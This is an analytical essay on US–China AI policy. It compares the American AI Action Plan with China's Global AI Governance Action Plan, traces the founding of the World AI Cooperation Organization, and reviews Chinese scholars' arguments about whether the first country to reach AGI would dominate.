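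But Xiao's description soon became more accurate. Cai Cuihong and Wang report that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to examine state AI laws and allowed the Commerce Department to suspend funding to states whose laws did not meet the requirements.

Lu and Cai's claim that the administration had lost interest in ethics is partly right. The plan calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's standard guide to AI risks. It also orders a review of whether the consumer-protection cases opened under Biden were holding back AI.

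The plan also contains a fair amount on safety, which neither Xiao nor Lu and Cai mentioned. It calls for research into how to control AI systems and how they reach their answers. Government experts would test the most advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

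Chatham House more accurately criticized the plan for not calling for global collaboration on AI safety. Without that, Lu and Cai's proposals for red lines and shared testing had little to build on.

By 2026, deregulation no longer fully described the policy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved so good at hacking that by May the administration was considering government reviews of new models. Cai Cuihong and Wang argued that Trump freed AI companies when they added to his power and restrained them when they threatened it. They may be right, but a government worried about cyberattacks would have reacted in much the same way.

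### Ideological tests for AI models

The plan contains two tests for political content in AI models' output. Under the first, which applies to American companies, federal agencies should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Cai Cuihong and Wang argued that Trump's "unbiased" AI itself reflected a conservative ideology.

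The plan's wording partly supports these critics. It calls for removing diversity and climate change from a risk guide, which is a political choice, and for open models "founded on American values". Defenders can answer that the rule on slanted models is narrow, because companies could still sell a model with any slant to buyers other than the federal government.

The second is the requirement that the Commerce Department check Chinese models for party propaganda and censorship and publish the results where appropriate. Xiao, Lu and Cai, and Cai Cuihong and Wang all passed over this, although it was one of the few places where the plan accused Chinese products directly. They may have thought it minor compared with chips and exports. A reply would also have been difficult to write, because Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since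 2023, so American testers were bound to find some propaganda or censorship.

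## Was China's global governance plan a reply to Washington's?

China almost certainly did not write its Global AI Governance Action Plan as a reply to the American AI Action Plan. It released the 13-point plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published the American one, but the release took place at an annual conference, and most of the plan's ideas dated from 2023 or 2024. Many foreign journalists still reported the plan as a reply, and the Global Times contrasted it with other countries' plans. The Foreign Ministry's account of the conference did not mention the American plan.

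### Li Qiang's speech

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference by complaining that "global AI governance is still fragmented", because countries differ widely in their rules and ideas about regulation. He wanted a framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. He also complained that a few countries and companies hold the key resources. In *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*, Cairns quotes his warning that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and enterprises.

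Li did not name the United States, but Cairns, reporting for CNN, took the remark as a reference to American limits on chip exports, which were causing a shortage in China. "Controls and restrictions" could hardly have meant anything else. The complaint about concentration in a few countries is more awkward for Beijing, because China is one of them. According to Cairns, China has published more generative AI patents every year since 2017 than all other countries combined.

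Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla appeared at the conference. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told the audience that China and the United States should work together to keep the world stable and AI under human control.

### The 13 points

Formally, the conference issued the plan, not the State Council. A reporter who asked the Foreign Ministry about the plan said the meeting had "adopted" it, but the spokesman said only that it "was released", and the text lists no signatories. But the Foreign Ministry publishes the plan on its website and describes it as a Chinese contribution, so it is a fair guide to China's position.

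China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is a list of things that "we need to" do, addressed to governments, companies, researchers and individual citizens everywhere. Its points overlap a good deal, but they cover roughly five subjects:

- Countries should build clean power, networks and data centres, and use AI in manufacturing, farming, health care and schools. Governments should set an example in their own public services.
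- Developers should share open-source models, documentation and data across borders, and countries should "reduce and remove technology barriers".
- AI should use less energy and water, with common efficiency standards and low-power chips.
- International standards bodies should agree on technical norms, and countries should test AI systems for risks, sort them into tiers, and share information about threats and emergencies.
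- The United Nations should be the "main channel" for global rules, and leading AI countries should help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training.

The plan has no budget, deadlines or penalties, and it assigns no tasks to any agency. It does not mention AGI or military uses of AI. The line about technology barriers is the closest it comes to a complaint about chip controls. It calls for the free flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources. Each government would presumably decide for itself what is sensitive, so Washington could include advanced chips.

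The plan's 13 points do not mention the proposed organisation, although Li announced it on the same day as the plan. They support two bodies within the UN instead: a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments.

### How Beijing presented the plan

On 29 July, the Chinese broadcaster Shenzhen TV asked the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun to "further brief us" on the conference, an open question that let him say as much as he wanted. In the ministry's transcript, he lists four results: Li's suggestions on sharing, cooperation and common rules; the 13 points; the proposed organisation; and an exhibition with more than 800 companies.

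Guo said the plan drew on other countries' experience and offered "China's wisdom". He described the organisation as a response to the wishes of the Global South (developing countries) and as a public good China was contributing to the world. He did not mention the American plan, although he had used some of the same phrases five days earlier when AFP asked him about it. He said only "Please stay tuned" when a Japanese reporter asked about the trade talks in Stockholm.

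Zhang and Chen (2025) complained in the Global Times article *China issues action plan for global AI governance* that some Western media had portrayed the plan as part of a US-China contest. They quoted an analyst who had told the US broadcaster CNBC that "the two camps are now being formed", with China keeping to the multilateral approach and Washington building a camp aimed at China.

Their rebuttal came from an unnamed Chinese expert, who said the race was more "a contest of visions" than of technologies, and would be decided by whose path of development appeals to the rest of the world. The expert rejected the idea that China was dividing the world but still described two rivals competing for followers, which concedes most of CNBC's point.

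The article also said that "some other countries' AI development plans" concentrated on technical competition while China's put people first. This evidently referred to the American plan, published four days before. The passage appears among the remarks of Song Yizhe, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey in England, who seems to have supplied the contrast.

On 30 July, China's international broadcaster CGTN ran an opinion piece, *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), that called the organisation an answer to a "governance vacuum". Xu's examples of inadequate efforts were the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, the Hiroshima Process of the G7 group of rich democracies, and a UN advisory body. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and supports the UN body, so Xu was describing a gap in international arrangements rather than answering Trump.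 The essay's details are unreliable. It described voting rights for companies and a fund financed by royalties on commercial AI, neither of which appears in later accounts of the founding agreement.

### Was it written as a reply?

The timing is the most obvious evidence that China's plan was a reply to Washington's. In *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Graham Brookie writes that the closeness of the two announcements "is no coincidence". He does not explain who was reacting to whom, and each date has an ordinary explanation. Trump's order of 23 January gave officials 180 days to produce the American plan, so it was due on 22 July. Shanghai has hosted the World AI Conference since 2018, according to Cairns, and an event with 800 companies and ministers from some 30 countries could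 not have been organised in three days.

The conference had also produced a governance document in July 2024, when Li Qiang again opened the event. It issued the Shanghai Declaration on global AI governance at a time when the US had no AI Action Plan for China to answer.

Most of the content was older as well. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, already called for respect for national sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries and tests of AI systems according to their level of risk. In September 2024 China followed it with a plan to help other countries build their AI abilities. According to Zhang and Chen's summary, that plan covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and security. Those subjects take up much of the 13 points. The 2024 document was also called an action plan, so even the name is weak evidence of a reply to Washington.

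The 2023 initiative was blunter than the 2025 plan. It opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", whereas the plan only calls for fewer technology barriers. If the drafters revised their text to answer Trump, they made it milder. Li's speech was sharper than the plan, and his staff could have changed a line or two in three days, but his complaint about monopoly was already in the initiative.

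The appeal to developing countries is also weak evidence of a reply, because China had been making it for years. It may have worked better after 23 July, when China could offer help without asking anyone to join an alliance, but that would show only that the American plan was useful to Beijing.

A more careful version of the claim is that Chinese officials knew for six months that an American plan was coming and prepared a contrast in advance. Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule this out, but the content of China's plan can be explained without it, and the plan leaves out most of what was distinctive in the American one, such as the accusations against China. The closest it comes to a rival offer is its promise of infrastructure and "supply-demand matchmaking" for developing countries, which could compete with American export packages.

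The whole series of documents is more plausibly a response to American policy in general. Xi announced the 2023 initiative one day after the Biden administration tightened its controls on AI chips. The timing was probably another coincidence, since he was speaking at a long-planned summit, but his objection to coercive measures was plainly about such controls. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, an analysis on an American law and security website, says that China's image as a champion of multilateralism has taken shape "in direct opposition" to export controls and talk of American dominance. On this view, China was continuing an argument with Washington that had begun well before Trump's second term.

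China's plan was not written as a reply to Washington's, but parts of the Chinese and foreign press presented it as one, the foreign press more openly. CNN's headline contrasted China's proposal with a United States that "goes it alone", and Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) treated the two documents as a pair. The Global Times adopted the comparison but objected to talk of camps. The Foreign Ministry had less need to comment because reporters were already drawing a contrast that suited it.

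### Opposed visions or similar strategies?

Foreign analysts disagreed about how different the two plans were. Konstantinos Komaitis, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, saw a battle between "rival digital worldviews", with China standing for state control and the United States for open markets and liberal norms. Brookie went further, writing that China ultimately wants to replace the existing international order with one centred on state control.

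The 13 points don't state this. Readers like Brookie infer it from the repeated phrase "respecting national sovereignty", which in Chinese diplomacy usually means that no outsider should tell a government how to run its internet or treat its citizens. In the same collection, Iria Puyosa similarly noted that Chinese talk of "secure" data flows often signals a wish to keep data under state control. Many African governments might welcome such language, but digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America worry that it will lead to surveillance.

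Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* also stresses the differences, contrasting an American plan that dismisses environmental concerns and strips away regulation with a Chinese one that calls for energy and water standards and a common safety framework. These contrasts are real, but they partly reflect the kind of document each government published. The White House was instructing its own agencies, while China was addressing the world, and almost any government sounds more generous when it does that. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with China's domestic AI policy, which is also mainly about growth.

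The same website's other analysis, *The AI Action Plans*, makes that kind of comparison and finds the two countries converging. Just Security identifies three shared aims:

- Both governments want companies and public services at home to adopt AI faster. The Biden administration had cared more about the most powerful models, and Beijing had spent several years cracking down on its technology companies.
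- Both promote their own AI abroad, with government help for exporters and support for open-source models. American support for open models became much warmer under Trump, while Chinese companies gained models good enough to compete after DeepSeek's success.
- Both treat safety as a real concern that should not slow development. Washington reached this position by caring less than before, and Beijing by slowly paying more attention to the dangers of the most advanced models.

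According to the analysis, the American plan is more detailed on safety, though the two governments' rhetoric would suggest the opposite. China's plan calls for "timely risk assessment" but, unlike the American plan, does not say who should assess what.

Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, was making the opposite case, but her account supports the argument about exports. She contrasted a haphazard American approach with a Chinese strategy developed over years. She wrote that the strategy includes selling complete systems such as Huawei's "AI in a Box", often with financial incentives and follow-up training that promotes Chinese ideas about governing technology. The American "full-stack" packages came later and are much the same. Thibaut thought Washington had copied the product but overlooked the diplomacy that helps sell it.

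The convergence argument describes the two governments' actions more accurately than the talk of rival worldviews does, but it is less convincing about who should write the rules. Washington planned to favour members of its alliance, as Just Security acknowledges. China wanted decisions made in the UN, where every country has a vote and developing countries are the majority. That suits China's interests as well as an alliance suits America's, but a country such as Kenya would have a vote in the UN, while its treatment under Washington's plan would depend on whether it belonged to the alliance.

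### The organisation by late 2026

Little happened in public for three months after Li's proposal. On 1 November 2025, Xi Jinping raised the proposal at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, suggesting that members could cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that this was the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit.

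As late as July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Then, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

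Xi announced the new body the day after the first signing and called it a response to the Global South, as Guo had a year earlier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling the body a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Guterres was being polite to his hosts, but his description fits the longer history better than the idea of a hurried response to Trump.

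SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and India and Nigeria are not members either. SESEC repeats a Chinese centre's estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and people. This seems generous, since they have closer to two-fifths of the world's people, and more than 40 percent of those live in China. Most of the other members have limited technology of their own.

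The organisation has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its first priority is to train people and spread AI technology in developing countries, and its second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Chinese companies are the obvious suppliers, so the organisation may do for Chinese AI some of what Washington's export programme is meant to do for American AI. SESEC compares it to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

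So far the new body does not look like a regulator. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. On paper, then, members can also buy American technology. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council had predicted in 2025 that China might soon create an "ICANN for AI", after the American-based organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. But the new body controls nothing comparable to the domain name system, which every website depends on.

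The organisation's third priority is to support the UN, and its founding agreement follows the UN Charter. But it is independent, and Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, points out that it operates outside the UN system. This is in tension with the 13 points, which made the UN the main channel. Beijing can reply that the organisation complements the UN, much as Western governments say the G7's work on AI does. Analysts cited by TNW see the organisation as an alternative to the G7's work and to the EU's AI Act, so Washington is not its only competitor.

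China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported, Guo said that China was the first member to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running. A commentary in the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, praised the speed of ratification and repeated Li's complaint from the previous year that global AI governance is badly fragmented.

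## Do Chinese scholars think the first country to reach AGI will dominate?

Most Chinese scholars who have written about this doubt that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, though few answer the American argument directly. Some criticise the comparison with the atomic bomb, and others think the United States and China depend on each other too much for either to dominate. But two military academics expect AGI to give an enormous advantage to whoever strikes first. The head of an AGI institute in Beijing called for a Chinese crash programme in 2023, well before the American commission proposed one for the United States.

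### The argument for first-mover dominance

The case for racing to AGI has three steps:

1. There is a finish line. AGI is a definite achievement, and one country can reach it before the others.
2. The winner quickly becomes much more powerful, because AGI speeds up its science, its economy and its weapons development.
3. Rivals can't catch up before the winner has turned its head start into a lasting advantage.

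The commission assumed there was a finish line when it called for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). A country can acquire a bomb, but it is less obvious that it can acquire a level of general ability. Commissioner Jacob Helberg's remark that fast-moving technologies often shift the balance of power supports the second step but not the third. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, makes the same assumptions. It aimed at US "domination" and also proposed programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

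Writers who accept all three steps still disagree about how large the advantage would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races*. *Nuclear Fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, comes close to this view and describes a monopoly that could last almost for ever. By comparison, America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Weisiger (2025) is more cautious in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks AGI would probably give its developer military advantages, but questions what exactly they would be.

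The American argument that the first country to reach AGI will dominate is far from settled, even among Americans. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that AGI's effect on the rivalry with China had still received comparatively little rigorous study. The argument also assumes, though its supporters often don't say so, that the winning country could control its own AGI.

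Few Chinese authors mention the American initiatives when they discuss whether the first country to reach AGI will dominate. The CCID article in the Global Times responded to the commission, and Li Zheng compared Stargate with nuclear and space projects. Of the scholars below, only Lu Chuanying mentions any of the three initiatives, citing Stargate and the AI Action Plan. The others discuss first-mover dominance in general, so presenting their views as responses to those initiatives would be misleading.

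### Lu Chuanying on the finish line

In an earlier paper, Lu and Cai Yue accused Washington of trying to lock in its lead. In June 2026, Lu compared American and Chinese routes to AGI in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua's CISS.

In Lu's view, the United States follows a "model-centric path". It treats AGI as the ultimate goal and concentrates resources on ever stronger models, leaving most of the work to a few large companies. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", which treats AGI as a basic capability to build into the country's development rather than a single end-point. The state coordinates computing networks, data and opportunities to use AI, which leaves room for several technical approaches.

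Lu doubts the finish line mainly because nobody knows which technical route leads to AGI, when anyone will get there or how it will change society. A country that concentrates on one route can make breakthroughs quickly, but it has little room to adjust if the route fails. Spreading the effort is more stable, but it takes more coordination and makes breakthroughs harder to predict. Lu considers both approaches rational and neither superior.

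This weakens the first step but doesn't refute it. A country that bets on the wrong route could lose, but the first to find the right one could still gain a great deal. Even if AI improves gradually, without a clear finish line, one country can still be ahead when the lead starts to matter.

Lu also oversimplifies American policy. He writes that a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure was built around Stargate, but Biden signed the order a week before the companies announced the venture. He also wrongly counts the AI Action Plan as an executive order. His claim that Washington treats AGI as its ultimate goal fits the commission and OpenAI better than the Trump administration, which The Wire China found more sceptical about AGI than Biden's had been. But Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has a similar reading. He writes in *China, United States and AI Race*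 that Americans tend to define the contest as a race to self-improving AGI.

Di Dongsheng, a political economist in Beijing, urges China to compete for users and data in third countries with open-source models and low prices, according to the introduction to his *China's AI Strategy*. Whether China is right to focus on winning customers depends on whether the first country to reach AGI would dominate, because a large market share would be little protection against a rival whose AGI had transformed its science and armed forces.

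### Su and Jia on the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), both of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made the most detailed Chinese case against the nuclear analogy in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), published in a Peking University journal. Many of the people they criticise want to restrain AI rather than race to develop it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, wants to limit the spread of the most powerful models. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison looked to nuclear arms control for ways to stop an AI arms race, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But people who want to race also often picture AI as a single overwhelming technology, so much of the criticism applies to them too.

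Su and Jia divide the mistake into two errors. One, the "disruptive technology" error, is to conclude that AI and nuclear technology must be alike because each stands out from everything else in its time. They object that standing out only shows that both are unusual.

The theory behind this error is that a country rises by mastering the leading technology of its age before others do. In response, Su and Jia cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that how widely a technology spreads through an economy matters more. Electrification took about 50 years to raise productivity growth. If AI is similar, the first country to build AGI may gain less than the one that uses it best, which is an objection to the second step.

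Su and Jia also doubt that a leading country could keep AI to itself. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has limited uses. AI depends on open-source sharing, and its value comes from use in many settings. Su and Jia think it resembles solar power more than nuclear power. They borrow this contrast from the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who distinguished technologies that need central control from those that people can manage themselves.

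The "Cold War" error is to liken China and the United States to the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet and American blocs hardly traded with each other and competed for global supremacy. Su and Jia describe today's world as multipolar, with the Chinese and American economies closely connected and a rivalry that is not zero-sum. They also think the analogy makes the rivalry worse because it convinces both sides that they must win. They write that some people sincerely believe the comparison, but that American hawks also use it to win support at home for a harder line on China.

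Their main example is the Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025, which the Foreign Ministry condemned. They see it as an attempt to control AI the way Cold War governments controlled nuclear materials. Inspectors can watch for uranium, plutonium and large facilities, but algorithms and data spread more easily. In their view, DeepSeek showed that the blockade could not work, more because anyone could use the company's open models than because China had broken through the blockade.

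Su and Jia would replace nuclear-style control with a mix of flexible rules, including risk ratings, audits and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under supervision. They want governments, companies and researchers to help write the rules. They also say experts should calm the public by comparing AI to less frightening things, such as electricity, the steam engine and food safety. Their other suggestions are aspartame and polyethylene, because AI is also an ingredient in other products. They warn against letting superintelligence and doomsday scenarios draw attention away from present problems.

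The comparison with solar power fits the use of AI much better than its development. Anyone can download an open model, but training the best ones takes scarce chips and enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford. DeepSeek shows that a follower can catch up quickly, which is good evidence against the third step, but someone might still be able to restrict the supply of computing power. Su and Jia's proposed rules would also do little about a country on the verge of a decisive lead, a case they hardly consider. They use the Chinese term for AGI to include today's large language models, so they may not have had the commission's kind of system in mind.

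### Cai Cuihong on rivals that need each other

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts much more of the American argument. In *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* (Cai, 2025), she asks whether AI makes war more likely between a rising power and an established one, the danger Graham Allison called the "Thucydides Trap".

Cai argues that AI progress compounds because a leading country can use its lead in computing power, data and models to improve all three, so the balance of power could shift within years instead of decades. She writes that the order in which countries master general AI has become a key variable in the strategic balance. She cites a Federal Reserve report that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. She also notes that American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's.

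She also explains why governments might race even if the advantage turned out to be small. During the Cold War each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but nobody can measure a rival's AI from outside. Washington fears it will soon lose its lead, and Beijing fears export controls will keep it behind for good, so each can easily mistake the other's precautions for an attack.

Cai parts company with the Americans at the third step. She gives three reasons why the rivals remain tied together:

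- **Supply chains.** No country can make advanced AI alone. The United States designs the chips, a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture the chips. China provides rare earths, packaging and a huge market.
- **Common dangers.** Neither country can protect itself alone from AI-driven cyberattacks, deepfakes or systems that escape control, so both need at least minimal cooperation.
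- **Shared research.** Scientists and programmers in both countries use the same open-source tools and tests, which spreads knowledge and makes misjudgements less likely.

She adds that different companies and countries lead in chips, models and applications, so AI hegemony can hardly concentrate in one place. She calls the result "symbiotic rivalry", in which the two sides compete hard inside a system that neither can destroy without seriously harming itself.

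The argument about supply chains is weaker than it looks because, by Cai's own account, the United States and its allies control over 90 percent of the supply of high-end chip-making equipment. America depends on several countries, but most of them are its partners, and China depends on those partners too. This may not give Washington complete control, but it does give it more leverage than Beijing.

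Cai advises Beijing to join in global research and rule-making, but also to become self-reliant in chips and models. Self-reliance is sensible for a country under export controls, but each step towards it removes some of the mutual dependence that is supposed to keep the peace. She argues both that AI's sudden leaps make the established power more anxious and that the old theory no longer applies because it assumed slow shifts of power. But a faster shift could just as well make the old danger worse.

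### Military advantage

Rong and Hu (2025), two scholars at China's National Defense University, went further than Cai in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article in the army's official newspaper, PLA Daily. The article appeared on 21 January 2025, the day Trump announced Stargate. Rong and Hu reject the common view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They write that AGI's effect will be "entirely different", above all because it will speed up science and technology.

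Hu Xiaofeng, a former major general who designed the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and Rong Ming make a very strong version of the second step of the American argument. They expect autonomous weapons with AGI to favour the attacker so strongly that the best defence would be to strike first, and they write that the weaker side "may have no opportunity to act at all". They end by urging readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it.

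But Rong and Hu think AGI will spread more easily than nuclear weapons, because it is simpler to use and to combine with existing equipment. They also question whether anyone could control it, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he knew of no case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The first country to develop AGI might therefore be unable to use it safely. They write that AGI would be much less useful as a deterrent if the country's commanders refused to let it fire weapons.

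This is a signed article, so it doesn't commit the armed forces to anything. The English translator found no follow-up in later Chinese military writing, which turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models. But two months after the commission's report, Chinese officers could read in their own newspaper that AGI might decide a war.

Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection as Lu, is more worried about instability than about defeat. He expects AI to have limited effects at the level of individual weapons, and larger ones once commanders use it to run whole campaigns. He sees the greatest danger at the nuclear level, where AI could help the stronger country find the other's nuclear forces, which would tempt it to destroy them before they could be used in retaliation. The weaker country, fearing this, might feel it had to "use it or lose it".

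Qi's scenario is the most concrete account in these Chinese works of how a lead in AI could become decisive. As long as China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, Washington could not use AGI to dictate terms without enormous risk. If AI took that ability away, the lead would matter far more. But trying to gain such a lead could start a war before either side had won, so Qi warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both sides want to change the balance in their own favour, not just protect what they have.

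Qi suggests a deliberately limited crisis channel between the two militaries. They would use it to check whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and to quickly exchange a few facts, such as the time, the sector affected and the steps taken to contain it. It would not be used to settle who was to blame. He models the channel on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, so he finds the Cold War more useful than Su and Jia do. He also calls the contest for military AI a "classic zero-sum dynamic", whereas they deny that the wider rivalry is zero-sum. Both views could be right, since two countries can benefit from trade while their militaries compete for the same advantage.

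Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) draw a more competitive conclusion from similar fears. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, they warn that US military use of AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and set off an arms race. They want global rules for military AI, but they also want China to strengthen its own AI-based fighting power considerably, which Washington would probably see as another reason to race.

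### Chinese calls to race

In March 2023, Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, suggested to China's national political advisory body that the country treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* reports that he wanted China to seize the "global strategic high ground" in technology and industry. The American commission made a similar comparison, to the Manhattan Project, 20 months later.

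Zhu repeated the argument at the following year's session, telling reporters that AGI had become the commanding height of global technological competition and that talent was the key to winning (Huanqiu, *委员通道丨朱松纯*, 2024). He had started AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities, and eight more universities had joined a doctoral programme. Zhu's institute would benefit from a national AGI effort, but so would many of the Americans who call for one.

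Zhu thinks AGI is worth racing for, but that there is more than one way to reach it. In January 2025 he said that the race was a struggle over technology, but even more over who controls the narrative, as reported in Yuan Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. He thought China should not simply follow the American focus on large language models, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. It should also try to model human thinking, improve algorithms and build systems that learn from small amounts of data. Lu uses the variety of routes to question whether the race has a finish line, whereas Zhu thinks it gives a country with fewer chips a chance to reach AGI first.

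The CCID author who drew lessons from the Manhattan Project also saw AGI as very valuable, but neither that author nor Zhu argued that the winner would have permanent power over the loser.

Chinese officials also favour being first, though usually in AI generally rather than AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", as translated in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. The article treats this as a sign of AGI ambitions, but Xi did not use the term. The translator of the PLA Daily article objects that much of Jamestown's other evidence depends on the Chinese phrase for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI.

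China's 2017 AI plan had already set the goal of a "first mover advantage". CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* interprets this as a lead that would keep growing, because AI is expected to produce better AI. But Chinese planners may have meant only the ordinary benefits of entering a new industry early.

### Could a short lead become a long one?

The strongest argument against the Chinese sceptics is that AI could be used to improve AI, and Chinese readers have had access to this argument. A Huanqiu article relays Eric Schmidt's explanation that the United States lost its nuclear advantage within a few years because the Soviet Union obtained the same technology. But he argues that a country with AGI could use it to develop better AGI, and so take the lead in every field of science and technology.

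If AGI made research ten times faster, a country that got it three months before its rival would complete two and a half years of work at the old pace before the rival caught up. That could put it a whole generation ahead in weapons or medicines, whereas a three-month lead today means a slightly better chatbot.

The rival would still arrive three months later, and its research would then speed up too. With equal resources and equally good methods, it would stay three months behind, although its disadvantage at any given moment could be huge. To dominate for good, the leader would have to use those months to stop the rival, for example by disabling its computers or its nuclear forces. The leader could also pull further ahead if it had more chips to run its AI researchers, and by Cai's figures the United States has more than five times as much high-end computing power as China.

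This reply is strongest against Su and Jia's example of electrification. Factory owners took decades to reorganise production around electric motors, but an AI company can use a better model in its own research immediately. Su and Jia's point about diffusion still applies later, because a country must build and test new weapons and factories before a discovery makes it more powerful. Nobody knows how much AGI would shorten that stage.

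Cai's argument is somewhat stronger, since she accepts that a lead can compound. A leader that still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories could not cut itself off from the world, but it wouldn't need to if those suppliers were its allies. Open-source research helps followers only while leading companies keep publishing, and a company with a decisive model would have good reasons to keep it secret.

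Experience so far supports the sceptics on the third step, because Chinese companies have stayed close behind the American leaders. No lead had become permanent by late 2026, but that is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI does most of the research.

Some Chinese scholars take seriously the possibility that the first country to reach AGI will dominate. In March 2026 a Fudan University centre published a Chinese version of a report on AGI strategy by the American research organisation RAND. In its introduction, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan Luming (2026) wrote that the editors were most struck by China and the United States' shared interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This concern would be unnecessary if, as Cai argues, AI hegemony could hardly concentrate in one place.

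## Did China answer with a state project of its own?

China did not announce a state project to build AGI after the three American plans. It created an AI investment fund, told industries and local governments to use AI more widely, and mentioned AGI in a five-year plan in 2026. Some of this work began before the American announcements, and American chip controls influenced it more visibly than any of the three plans. Two government researchers urged China to learn from Stargate, but much of what they described was never part of Stargate.

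### Advice from the Chinese Academy of Sciences

In *Challenge and Enlightenment of the US "Stargate Project"* (2025), Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang of the academy's policy institute set out the risks Stargate posed to China and the lessons it offered. The science ministry commissioned their research as part of a study of how China plans science and technology. The study's reference number begins with 2024, so the ministry probably ordered it before the companies announced Stargate.

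Li and Yang thought the most direct risk was a tighter technology blockade. They wrote that the Biden administration's chip rule of 13 January 2025 cut China off from almost all advanced AI chips, and that Stargate had strengthened these controls further. But the rule came out eight days before Trump announced Stargate, and his officials said in May that they would scrap it.

They also expected Washington to write technical standards that would shut out Chinese products, and to press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to join its export controls. They feared stronger American competition in cloud computing and self-driving cars, and cyberattacks that used AI to steal Chinese training data. Their warning that American companies might take over China's own market for AI in factories and finance is harder to reconcile with the blockade, since those companies can't easily dominate a market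 where Washington won't let them sell their technology.

Li and Yang wrote that the Americans had set a clear goal, AGI, and given it the same priority as defence. They argued that China should likewise set clear goals for AI and pool the resources of government, companies and universities. They wanted companies to lead much of the work, and the state to build data centres and computing networks ahead of demand and attract more talented researchers. The CCID column on the AGI proposal had drawn similar lessons about concentrating resources.

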